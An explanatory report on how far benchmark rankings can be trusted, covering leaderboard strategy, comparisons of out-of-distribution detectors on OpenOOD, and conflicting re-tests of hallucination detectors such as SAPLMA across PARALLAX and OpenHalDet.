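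Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models in advance. No model may then score higher than one its maker ranked above it. If Cohere had ranked the Aya copy that scored 1,052 first, the other copy's score would have dropped from 1,069 to 1,052. Since nobody knows beforehand which copy will score higher by chance, entering two gives almost no advantage on average. However, a company may not know which of its models is better, or may misreport the order to protect a model that competes in a separate category. Hays and colleagues note that private tests can help a company work out the order, and do not bias the ranking if the public score uses only fresh votes. Detection researchers could borrow the idea by naming their main variant before they see any test results.

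Extra tries matter more when scores are close together, and Arena scores are getting closer. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models each developer as dividing its investment among skills such as coding and mathematics to maximise its average win rate minus its costs. In this model, developers that are similarly good at turning investment into skill can end up with similar products, while those with different strengths can stay distinct. Their overall performance can still converge if returns diminish and developers improve most where they lag.

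Arena's records fit that pattern. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between first and tenth place fell by 53%, and the gap between first and 50th by 66%. When a developer released a new flagship model, its score in a category improved by an extra 4.8 points for every ten points it had trailed the best rival there. Developers still kept some of their particular strengths. Raman and colleagues caution that these findings don't show that leaderboards caused the convergence. Their model also rewards win rate rather than rank, so it leaves out the special value of coming first. Nobody appears to have fitted either model to detectors.

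*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides some evidence against widespread gaming. It estimated models' capabilities twice, once from benchmarks on which leading companies had published results and once from other benchmarks. It found no statistically significant sign that developers optimised for the first group or reported scores selectively. But a benchmark needed only one published result to be in the first group, so the comparison could have missed a few heavily targeted benchmarks.

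### Evidence for a "state-of-the-art" claim

Authors often call the method with the highest average "state of the art", which suggests more than a narrow lead on one set of tests. Oh (2026), in *Position*, a paper from May 2026, proposes three checks on the leader of any pair:

| Check | A lead is fragile if |
| --- | --- |
| Size | The average lead is at most 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across datasets |
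| Consistency | The leader wins on 60% of the datasets or fewer |
| Stability | Removing 20% of the datasets or fewer can erase the lead |

SAPLMA's lead over MIND on Qwen3-8B in OpenHalDet, which rests on HotpotQA, fails the consistency and stability checks.

Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards for language, speech, vision, video, tabular data and forecasting, comparing up to 20 top models on each. The share of model pairs that failed at least one check ranged from 39% for a version of MMLU to 75% for a forecasting benchmark. The forecasting rate was 62% for the same models and datasets under an error measure that gives less weight to large errors. Adding more tests didn't necessarily lower the rate, which stayed about the same on MMLU whether Oh used seven subjects or all 57.

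These percentages depend partly on counting a pair as fragile after a single failure. Looser thresholds lower the rate, though on MMLU it stayed above 30% whichever threshold Oh varied. Pairs of nearly equal models will also fail often, even if nobody has claimed that one is much better. A lead that depends on a few datasets may still be real, if one method is good at some tasks and its rival at others. An engineer who needs the best average over the same mix of tasks can reasonably pick the leader.

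Oh suggests more modest wording, which requires no new experiments. "Ranks first on this benchmark" is accurate where "state of the art" may not be, especially if the authors also report how many datasets the method won.

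## OpenOOD: a common benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs

By 2021, researchers had published papers claiming state-of-the-art results for several OOD detectors. They usually showed that the new detector beat older ones on a handful of dataset pairs, each with one set of familiar images and one set of unfamiliar images. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested three well-known detectors with the same classifiers on the same 16 pairs, and none did best on every pair. Mahalanobis, the most successful, had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 pairs and than MSP on 14. But when the team trained the classifiers on only a tenth of the images, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on three pairs and MSP on seven.

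### Why the winner depends on the data

MSP, short for maximum softmax probability, relies on the classifier's confidence. For each class the classifier computes a number called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class i = exp(logit of class i) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

MSP takes the highest of these probabilities and treats a low value as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. If the logits for cat, dog and truck are 4, 2 and 0, the highest probability is 0.87. If they are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, it is only 0.51, so the image looks less familiar. ODIN refines MSP by rescaling the logits and slightly altering the image beforehand.

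Mahalanobis relies on distance instead. It uses the image's features, the numbers in the network's next-to-last layer. From the training images it computes the average features μ of each class, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary, separately and together. The distance of a new image with features h from a class is

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

and the score is the distance to the nearest class. A shift counts for more in a feature that rarely varies. Suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 1. A shift of 4 units adds 16/4 = 4 to the distance in the more variable feature, and 16 in the other. The weakness of this method is that Σ takes a lot of data to estimate. With 512 features it has 131,328 separate entries, and Tajwar and colleagues attribute the detector's poor results on small training sets to this step.

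They also built two toy datasets to show that neither approach is better in general. Each consists of points on a plane, with two familiar classes that a straight line separates perfectly. In one dataset, the unfamiliar points lie far from both the familiar points and the line. A linear classifier becomes more confident the further a point is from its line, so MSP scores every unfamiliar point as more familiar than the familiar ones and gets an AUROC of 0. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point gets 100. In the other dataset, the unfamiliar points lie close to the line, where the classifier's confidence is low, and MSP gets 100. The distance detector gets 32.5, which is worse than guessing, because a few stray familiar points also lie near the line while most of the familiar points are widely spread. Both methods classify every familiar point correctly, so classification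 accuracy doesn't reveal either failure.

Tajwar and colleagues concluded that "unfamiliar" covers too much for any one detector to be best at it, and recommended studying narrower problems.

### How OpenOOD runs its tests

OpenOOD kept the broad problem and standardised the test. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presented the first version, and Zhang and colleagues released version 1.5 in June 2023. Zhang's team compared the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. They also fixed a flaw in the first version. Some detectors train on sample unfamiliar images, and the classes in those samples overlapped with the classes in the test until version 1.5 separated them.

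Each test starts with a classifier for one of four sets of familiar images:

| Familiar images | Classifier | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
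| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

The numbers after CIFAR and ImageNet are class counts (1K means 1,000), and ResNets are a standard family of image networks. Near-OOD images resemble the training images more than far-OOD images do. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle, a photograph of a bottle is near-OOD and a handwritten digit is far-OOD. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to separate near from far by subject, so the team grouped the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Detectors' lower scores on ImageNet's near sets therefore follow from how the sets were grouped.

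The maintainers train each ResNet-18 three times, with 100 passes through the training images each time, and report the average and the spread. For ImageNet-1K they mostly use a ready-made network and report one result. If a detector has adjustable settings, the software tries different settings on a separate set of images and keeps the one with the best AUROC. This set has 1,000 images from held-out categories of Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR tests, and 1,763 from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet tests. The software also computes FPR@95 and the area under the precision-recall curve, but the main results are two AUROC averages, one over the near sets and one over the far sets.

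OpenOOD's public table, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), went online with version 1.5. Other researchers can run the evaluation software on their own detectors and submit the results, so the table may come to mix the maintainers' reruns with scores from researchers who have a stake in the results. In June 2026, OpenOOD's code page still listed version 1.5 as current.

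An extra set of tests, called full-spectrum detection, adds blurred, restyled and newly collected images of the familiar classes. A good detector should still treat these images as familiar, but most do this poorly, and their near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K typically falls by more than ten points. The ranking of methods also changes. MSP beats a method called MOS by 76.02 to 72.85 on the standard test, but loses by 60.79 to 66.17 on the full-spectrum test. For applications where users submit poor-quality photographs, the full-spectrum results are probably more relevant.

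### How the order changes between datasets

These are the near-OOD AUROC scores of five detectors in the 2023 results:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 88.03 | 80.27 | 83.34 | 76.02 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 58.69 | 61.93 | 55.44 |
| KNN | 90.64 | 80.18 | 81.57 | 71.10 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.20 | 82.38 | 78.17 |
| LogitNorm | 92.33 | 78.47 | 82.66 | 74.62 |

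KNN measures how far an image is from its nearest neighbours among the training images. ASH deletes most of the activity in a late layer of the network and simplifies the rest before computing a score. LogitNorm changes the classifier's training to make it less overconfident.

Of the 20 detectors that work with an ordinary trained classifier, KNN ranks first on CIFAR-10 but 15th of 19 on ImageNet-1K, while ASH goes from 16th to first. Luck in training can't explain the reversal, since the two are 15 points apart on CIFAR-10 and the standard deviation over the three runs is about one point for ASH and less for KNN. The choice of network may explain part of it. The ImageNet-1K test uses ResNet-50, and the two best detectors on that network, ASH and ReAct, do much worse on transformers, a newer type of network. RMDS, a variant of Mahalanobis, does much better on them.

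Mahalanobis scores below MSP in every column of this table and on all the far-OOD averages. Tajwar and colleagues had found that Mahalanobis beat MSP on 14 of their 16 pairs. They used a different network, different training and mostly different pairs, any of which could explain the difference. Both studies reran the detectors under uniform conditions, so rerunning does not guarantee a ranking that will hold elsewhere.

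A method can also rank high because its training images resemble the test images. Outlier exposure (OE) trains the classifier to be unsure about a set of unfamiliar sample images. It has the best near-OOD score on CIFAR-100, 88.30, but it scores 81.41 on the far-OOD sets, below G-ODIN, which scores 85.67 without using such samples. Zhang and colleagues point out that OE's sample images are similar to Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets.

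A user might care about speed as well as accuracy. MSP adds almost nothing to the classifier's running time, while ASH and KNN were among the detectors that took far longer.

### Tuning without unfamiliar images

People who deploy a detector seldom have anything like OpenOOD's tuning images. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*. Nobody knows in advance which unexpected inputs will turn up, and what counts as unfamiliar depends on the model. Realistic examples can be expensive, sensitive or impossible to collect, and a few examples may not represent the rest.

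In a February 2026 study, Mondal and colleagues tuned several leading detectors on different sets of unfamiliar images from OpenOOD and found that the choice of set changed error rates enough to reorder the detectors. They also tried three substitutes that need no unfamiliar images: random noise, familiar images with tiny changes computed to mislead the classifier, and classes held out from the training data. For the third, they retrained the classifier without some of its classes, treated those classes as unfamiliar, and chose the settings that worked best on average over many such splits.

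With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar ones, the AUROC scores were:

| Detector | Settings to tune | Tuned on noise | Tuned on misleading images | Tuned on held-out classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KNN | 1 | 89.55 | 89.55 | 89.60 |
| ASH | 1 | 74.19 | 77.03 | 76.77 |
| VRA | 3 | 71.82 | 85.68 | 86.22 |
| PLF | 7 | 82.47 | 84.70 | 85.55 |

VRA is behind ASH after tuning on noise but almost nine points ahead after tuning on misleading images. KNN, which has a single setting, barely changes here, but it can also depend heavily on the tuning data. With ImageNet-1K and ResNet-50, KNN's AUROC on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, is 63.79 after tuning on noise and 86.37 after tuning on misleading images.

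Mondal and colleagues describe their held-out classes as generally comparable to OpenOOD's tuning images. That seems fair for KNN, ASH and ReAct, which lose no more than 1.7 points on any of the benchmark's averages when tuned on the held-out classes. VRA and PLF, which have more settings, each lose over three points on ImageNet-1K's far sets. On its near sets, VRA scores higher than PLF with OpenOOD's tuning images (77.75 to 76.82) but lower with held-out classes (75.29 to 78.08). A company with no unfamiliar images to tune on would therefore choose the worse of the two if it followed the benchmark's ranking.

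The held-out method required Mondal and colleagues to retrain 50 classifiers for CIFAR-10 alone, which would be impractical for a large language model. Their final scores come from OpenOOD's test images, so they don't show how well any of these detectors would do on inputs from a deployed system.

### Old rows in new papers

Researchers can copy OpenOOD's results for older detectors into their own papers instead of rerunning those detectors. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) did this when presenting a detector that now has one of the best published near-OOD scores on ImageNet-200, an AUROC of 85.30. CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, published the paper in 2026.

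RankOOD uses a classifier's full ranking of the classes, not just the top one. For pictures of cats, a classifier may regularly rank dog second and truck last. An unfamiliar object may also get "cat" as its top class, but the rest of its ranking is less likely to match the usual order for cats.

The method first finds the order in which the classifier usually ranks the classes for images of each class. In the paper's example, a classifier correctly recognises 100 images of class 2. It ranks class 1 second in 80 of them, class 3 third in 75 and class 4 fourth in 80, so the usual order is 2, 1, 3, 4. When the order is less clear, an optimisation program picks the one with the highest total probability, using each class only once.

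Next, a new classifier trains on two goals together, naming the right class and reproducing the usual order. The second goal uses the Plackett–Luce formula, which treats a ranking as a series of draws without replacement:

probability of the order = product, over each place, of exp(logit of the class in that place) / sum of exp(logit) over that class and all later ones

For a new image, the detector looks up the usual order for the predicted class. It reduces the logits where the image's order differs, compares them with typical values for that class, and adds up the results, weighting each by its place in the order.

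The figures for the older detectors come from OpenOOD, including the standard deviations. In both papers, MSP scores 88.03 ± 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and ASH scores 82.38 ± 0.19 on ImageNet-200. The new table has a gap and a note saying so where OpenOOD has no result, as for the method CSI on ImageNet-200.

This practice has advantages. All the rows are results on the same test images, and researchers proposing a new detector can't make a rival look bad by running it carelessly. It also saves a lot of computing. CSI, for example, has no ImageNet-200 result because it needed more computing than even the maintainers could manage.

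The disadvantage is that the copied results keep their 2023 settings while the new method does not. Denipitiyage and colleagues trained RankOOD for 300 passes on ImageNet-200 and 500 on CIFAR, compared with OpenOOD's 100. On ImageNet-200's near sets, the best copied result is OE's 84.84, which RankOOD beats by 0.46 points. Unlike RankOOD, OE trained on sample unfamiliar images, although RankOOD does fit its weights on the benchmark's tuning images. Longer training might explain a lead that small, but checking this would require training OE for 300 passes as well.

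The paper also reports that RankOOD cuts FPR@95 by 4.3%. That is a relative reduction, from 52.30% to 50.05%, or 2.25 percentage points. The paper defines FPR@95 with familiar images as positive, the reverse of OpenOOD's definition. If RankOOD was scored with OpenOOD's evaluation software, as seems likely, only the paper's wording is wrong. Otherwise, RankOOD's row isn't comparable with the copied ones.

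Old backbone models are arguably a bigger problem than old settings. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier built on DINOv2, a network pre-trained on a very large image collection, beat an ordinary classifier of the same design in all their OOD tests. A new scoring method that gains half a point on ResNet-18 may be of little use to someone who can switch to a better network, and it may not work on that network.

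Aggregators can copy errors and omissions from papers. RankOOD uses "TinyImageNet" as another name for ImageNet-200, although in OpenOOD these are two different datasets. Wizwand, an aggregator that began with Papers with Code's data, lists RankOOD's 85.3 as the best near-OOD score on both, counting one result twice. For far-OOD detection on ImageNet-200, Wizwand ranks ASH first with 93.9. OpenOOD's own results include a higher score, 94.49 for NPOS, but RankOOD's tables leave NPOS out. Wizwand's leaderboard has 21 entries, the same number as RankOOD's shorter table, so it probably omits NPOS because it was copied from that table.

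### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar images

A benchmark can have mislabeled images as well as wrong settings. A photograph labeled unfamiliar may contain an object that the classifier knows, so a detector loses points for correctly treating it as familiar. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

Even a small share of such images can make a detector's score much worse, depending on the metric. Suppose a tenth of the images labelled unfamiliar show familiar things. A perfect detector can only guess on those, so its AUROC falls from 100 to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95. Its FPR@95 rises from 0 to 50%, because to catch 95% of the images labelled unfamiliar, it has to flag all the genuine ones and half of the mislabelled ones, and a threshold that low also flags half of all the familiar images. If familiar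 images count as positive, as in RankOOD's definition, the same detector's FPR@95 is 9.5%.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO in 2023 because earlier test sets for ImageNet contained such errors. They selected its 5,879 images by hand, and OpenOOD uses it as one of the two near sets for ImageNet.

Other flaws make the test too easy or unfair. OpenOOD excludes two older sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because resizing left visible traces in the images, and a detector can score well by spotting those traces without recognising anything unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues also criticise ImageNet-O, whose makers chose images that MSP gets wrong on a ResNet-50. MSP is bound to do badly on it, so a low score there is weak evidence of how MSP compares with other detectors. As of May 2023, a rival software library, PyTorch-OOD, still included all three sets.

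### Whether the detectors answer the right question

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that cleaner images and better scoring methods won't be enough. They mainly criticize detectors that rely on a classifier trained only on familiar classes, as most of those in OpenOOD's table do.

They start by pointing out that training rewards only features that help tell the familiar classes apart, so such a classifier, if trained on cars and trucks, need not learn what makes a dog different from both. An unfamiliar image can therefore end up with the same features as a familiar one. To demonstrate this, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7, barely better than guessing.

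Even when the features do differ, the differences that matter for detection depend on the unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues restricted Mahalanobis to the most informative combinations of features, which they found using the unfamiliar images themselves. Its AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made the results worse on others, so nobody could have picked them in advance.

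Confidence-based detectors also make mistakes because a classifier can have low confidence on a familiar image or high confidence on an unfamiliar one. Its confidence may be low on an ImageNet photograph that shows several objects, for example, because more than one label fits. The detectors could hardly tell such photographs from unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of around 60. On unfamiliar pictures of striped textures, the classifier was as confident as on familiar images, and the detectors did no better than chance.

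Li and colleagues conclude that these errors come from the approach itself, and that the usual remedies don't remove them. Adding a class for "anything else" helped only with objects similar to the examples in that class. Outlier exposure made a classifier over 10% less accurate on altered images of familiar things. Generative models, which estimate how probable an image x is among the familiar ones, also fall short. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar are proportional to

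p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a model of the familiar images supplies only the bottom half.

The best reply starts from the same formula. Nobody can fill in its top half without assuming something about the unfamiliar inputs, so every general-purpose detector has to use some substitute for the right question. Detectors should then be judged on how well their substitutes work, and some work well. ASH, for example, has an AUROC of 95.74 on ImageNet-1K's far sets. The network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks is also an extreme case, since a classifier with 1,000 classes has to learn far more distinctions. Li and colleagues themselves accept that training on many classes generally helps.

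The largest network they tested, trained on internet-scale data, still left an "irreducible" error of more than 5% on a difficult near-OOD set. "Irreducible" is too strong, because they measured the error with a linear classifier that had seen both familiar and unfamiliar features, and a non-linear detector might separate images that a linear one can't.

The reply is less convincing for near-OOD images. The best near-OOD score on ImageNet-1K in Zhang and colleagues' 2023 results is 82.16, for ASH on a network trained with artificially varied images, which means the detector still puts more than one pair in six in the wrong order. For these inputs, the narrower tests that Tajwar and colleagues recommended seem like a better guide than an overall rank. For example, a hospital worried about diseases missing from its training data could hold out a few of the diseases it has and see which detector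 flags them.

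## Hallucination detection: published scores against controlled re-tests

Hallucination detectors are even harder to compare than OOD detectors, because papers differ both in the answers they test and in how they judge whether each answer is true. Between August 2025 and June 2026, three teams re-tested well-known detectors under uniform conditions, and two of them got very different results on RAGTruth, a dataset that tests answers based on supplied documents. One team's version of the detector SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, while the other team's version had 0.78.

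### What the detectors measure

The cheapest detectors use the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens of its own answer. Perplexity is the usual choice:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token and T is the number of tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a perplexity of 1.41. If the last probability is 0.05 instead, the perplexity rises to 3.03, which suggests the answer is more likely to be a hallucination. Perplexity is a rough guide at best, because a token can be improbable when the model had several good ways to phrase the same fact, and a popular misconception can be very probable. A related method is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability of "false" as the score.

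Other detectors, including SelfCheckGPT, look for disagreement between repeated answers. SelfCheckGPT splits the original answer into sentences, and in one version a second, smaller model estimates how likely each of the other answers is to contradict each sentence. OpenHalDet, the rerun benchmark by Li and colleagues, averages these estimates for each sentence and uses the highest sentence average as the score for the whole answer.

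Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1932" and "It opened in 1932" count as the same answer. The score is

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the share of the first group, and so on. If three of five samples say that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, one says 1923 and one says 1930, the entropy is 0.95. It is 0 if all five agree and 1.61 if all five differ. A model that repeats the same falsehood every time gets a score of 0, which is the main weakness of this approach. It is also slow. With Llama-3.2-3B, Li and colleagues needed about 440 seconds to process up to 100 questions with either SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy, and 4.5 seconds with perplexity. Nearly all of the difference comes from generating five extra answers per question.

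SAPLMA and other probes use the model's hidden states instead. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who introduced SAPLMA in 2023, fed true and false statements to a language model, saved its hidden states and trained a small neural network on them to tell true statements from false ones. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it could not succeed just by memorising facts about one topic. PRISM, from *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024), adds a step before the probe by placing the text inside a prompt that makes true and false text easier to separate in the hidden states. The researchers write one such prompt, have the language model produce variants of it, and keep the variant that best fits the task.

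Probes run almost as fast as perplexity, but they need labelled examples. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that about 250 were enough for SAPLMA to come close to its best score on TruthfulQA.

### Labels from word overlap

Many papers on hallucination detectors have used ROUGE-L, originally a measure for summaries, to decide which answers are false. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and a reference answer share in the same order. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is the length of the sequence divided by the length of the reference. Researchers commonly label an answer a hallucination if the F1 score of the two is below 0.3.

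This rule produces obvious errors. If the reference is "1932", the answer "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932" has a precision of 1/7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.25, so it counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "in March 1932", the answer "in March 1923" has an F1 of 0.67 and counts as correct. With a one-word reference, every answer of six words or more fails, even if it is accurate. A detector that measures only answer length can therefore do well on this test.

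Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much this matters. They collected answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to questions from three datasets and labelled each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers. Of the answers that ROUGE labelled as hallucinations, only 40% were wrong according to these annotators, compared with 74% for the judge model. Both methods caught 96% of the wrong answers. The team deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these percentages don't describe ordinary answers. (The paper praises ROUGE's high precision in one section and criticises its low precision in another. The figures support the criticism.)

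These are the average AUROC scores over the three datasets:

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
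| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

Length-normalised entropy averages token probabilities over several samples, and the last three detectors measure how spread out the hidden states are. All six scores fall with Mistral, but three rise with Llama. The ranking also changes. With Llama, eRank ranks first under ROUGE labels but fourth under the judge's, while semantic entropy moves from third to first. Semantic entropy also scores best under the judge's labels with Mistral. A researcher who chose a baseline from the ROUGE columns would have picked the wrong one with either model.

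The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, is for perplexity with Mistral on one dataset, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues got this figure by dividing the drop by the new score instead of the old one. The normal calculation gives 31.5%, which is still a large drop. They also calculated drops inconsistently, so eRank's fall with Llama from 0.765 to 0.638 is 20.2% in one of their tables and 16.7% in another.

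Part of the problem is the format of the answers. When the prompt included five sample answers, the models imitated their style, and eRank's drop with Llama shrank to 4.2%. Perplexity with Mistral still dropped 20%. Janiak and colleagues also found that simple measures of answer length, such as the average length over several samples, could match or beat semantic entropy.

### Answers inside the prompt

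In PARALLAX, released in May 2026, Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that better labels don't help if a detector can find the answer in the test materials. The paper covers 22 methods, 12 models and six datasets, but they tested all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B. On the other 11 models, they tested SAPLMA, SelfCheckGPT and two versions of their own detector, DRIFT, using two of the datasets.

In four of the datasets, the model reads prepared answers instead of writing its own. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that the prompts in these datasets contain both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. A probe might therefore appear to detect something about the model's knowledge when it has learned to recognise differences in wording.

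A text-only control tests for this shortcut. It represents each answer by its words, giving more weight to rare ones, and calculates how similar the hallucinated answer is to the reference answer. Without using the language model, the control reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a set of question-and-answer pairs in which ChatGPT wrote the false answers. It scores 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

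The control's score of 0.98 is weaker evidence of a flawed test than it seems, because the control has the reference answer. Anyone with the correct answer can spot many false ones by comparing words, even on a good test. A detector can use this shortcut only if its input also includes the correct answer, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu say it does here. A classifier trained only on the wording of the answers, without the reference, would have been a fairer control.

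The other experiment is more convincing. DRIFT, which measures how hidden states change between four of the model's layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the prepared answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

But the shortcut doesn't explain most of the results. On HaluEval with the prepared answers, SAPLMA scored 0.54, PRISM 0.51 and MIND 0.48. These detectors gained nothing from having the same prompts as DRIFT. If their published scores elsewhere are too high, something else must be the cause, or these versions didn't work properly.

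SAPLMA did far better on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields with labels from an automatic judge. It scored 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 over the 12 models, the same as DRIFT, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56. A simplified DRIFT that joins the layers' hidden states without comparing them also averaged 0.88. Three years of work on more elaborate probes had apparently improved scores very little on this dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify HaluBench as free of the shortcut, and one of their diagrams shows the text control scoring about 0.50 on such datasets. But the control scores 0.77 on HaluBench in their main table, so some of the probes' success there may also come from wording.

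### Contradictory results on RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat RAGTruth as their main test because it has human labels and no answers in the prompt. They write that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, and call it an unsolved benchmark for detectors that use hidden states. But in their table, PRISM scores 0.39, and a detector that measures how much the hidden states vary over ten sampled answers scores 0.78. Both numbers also appear in the full table in the appendix, so the discrepancy is probably not due to a slip in one table.

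The team tested on a fifth of their 500 RAGTruth items, about 31 of one kind and 69 of the other. With so few items, a detector that guesses will usually score between 0.38 and 0.62, so PRISM's 0.39 is unimportant. By the same calculation, the 0.78 is very hard to attribute to luck. Either one of the team's own methods works on the benchmark they describe as unsolved, or their main table contains at least one error.

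Other results in the paper also conflict. DRIFT's score on the medical dataset is 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in a table of checks on high scores. On HaluBench, it is 0.91 in the main table and 0.80 in a table on transferring probes between datasets. The paper doesn't explain these differences. The broad finding that probes beat SelfCheckGPT on HaluBench is based on 12 models and is probably reliable, but individual scores need more caution.

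### How the leader changes with the backbone

In OpenHalDet, which Li and colleagues released in June 2026, each of four backbone models wrote its own answers, and GPT-4o-mini labelled them by comparing them with reference answers. These are some of the AUROC scores on RAGTruth, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
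| SAPLMA | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| PRISM | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| MIND | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Of the 16 detectors, PRISM scores best with Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA with Llama-3.2-3B, and MIND with both Qwen models. Someone who picked PRISM for its first place and then used it with Qwen3-8B would get 0.60, compared with 0.69 for perplexity, which needs no training. SAPLMA looks like the safest choice of the three probes, since it comes first or second with every backbone.

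The probes also have an advantage that the table doesn't show, because they learn from labelled answers to the same kind of question they are tested on. Li and colleagues train them on 60% of each dataset and test them on another 20%. Perplexity and SelfCheckGPT don't train on labelled answers. A company without labelled answers from its own users can't expect to match the probes' scores.

Some of the differences in OpenHalDet are too small to rank the methods. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.2-3B, where the test has only 154 answers, SAPLMA's 95% confidence interval is 0.68 to 0.82, and MIND's is almost identical. On TriviaQA, with 1,964 answers, MIND's interval of 0.85 to 0.88 is just above SAPLMA's 0.81 to 0.84. Li and colleagues give no intervals for RAGTruth. The intervals they do give account only for the choice of test answers, not for variation from retraining the probes or asking the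 judge again.

### Why SAPLMA scores 0.46 or 0.78

On RAGTruth, PARALLAX reports scores of 0.46 for SAPLMA and 0.39 for PRISM, while OpenHalDet reports 0.78 and 0.80 with Llama-3.1-8B. Small samples can't account for gaps this large.

The simplest explanation would be the backbone, since PARALLAX used Llama-3.3-70B, compressed to four bits per parameter to fit in memory. Li and colleagues ran that model too, but only on seven datasets, and RAGTruth is not one of them. Two of the seven, TruthfulQA and the question-answering part of HaluEval, do overlap with PARALLAX:

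| Detector, with Llama-3.3-70B | TruthfulQA, PARALLAX | TruthfulQA, OpenHalDet | HaluEval, PARALLAX | HaluEval, OpenHalDet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| PRISM | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| MIND | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Token probability | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.80 |

Large gaps remain even when the model is the same, so the choice of model can't fully explain them. In OpenHalDet, SAPLMA's score on RAGTruth also stays between 0.70 and 0.78 across four models of different sizes.

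The last row is the most informative because the two programs can hardly differ. PARALLAX uses the average log-probability of the tokens, and OpenHalDet uses perplexity, a transformation of that average that puts the answers in the same order. Even so, this detector scores 0.49 on HaluEval in one study and 0.80 in the other. On RAGTruth, it scores 0.52 in PARALLAX and between 0.62 and 0.74 in OpenHalDet. Rewritten code is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of this detector's gap, and the most likely causes are the answers and their labels.

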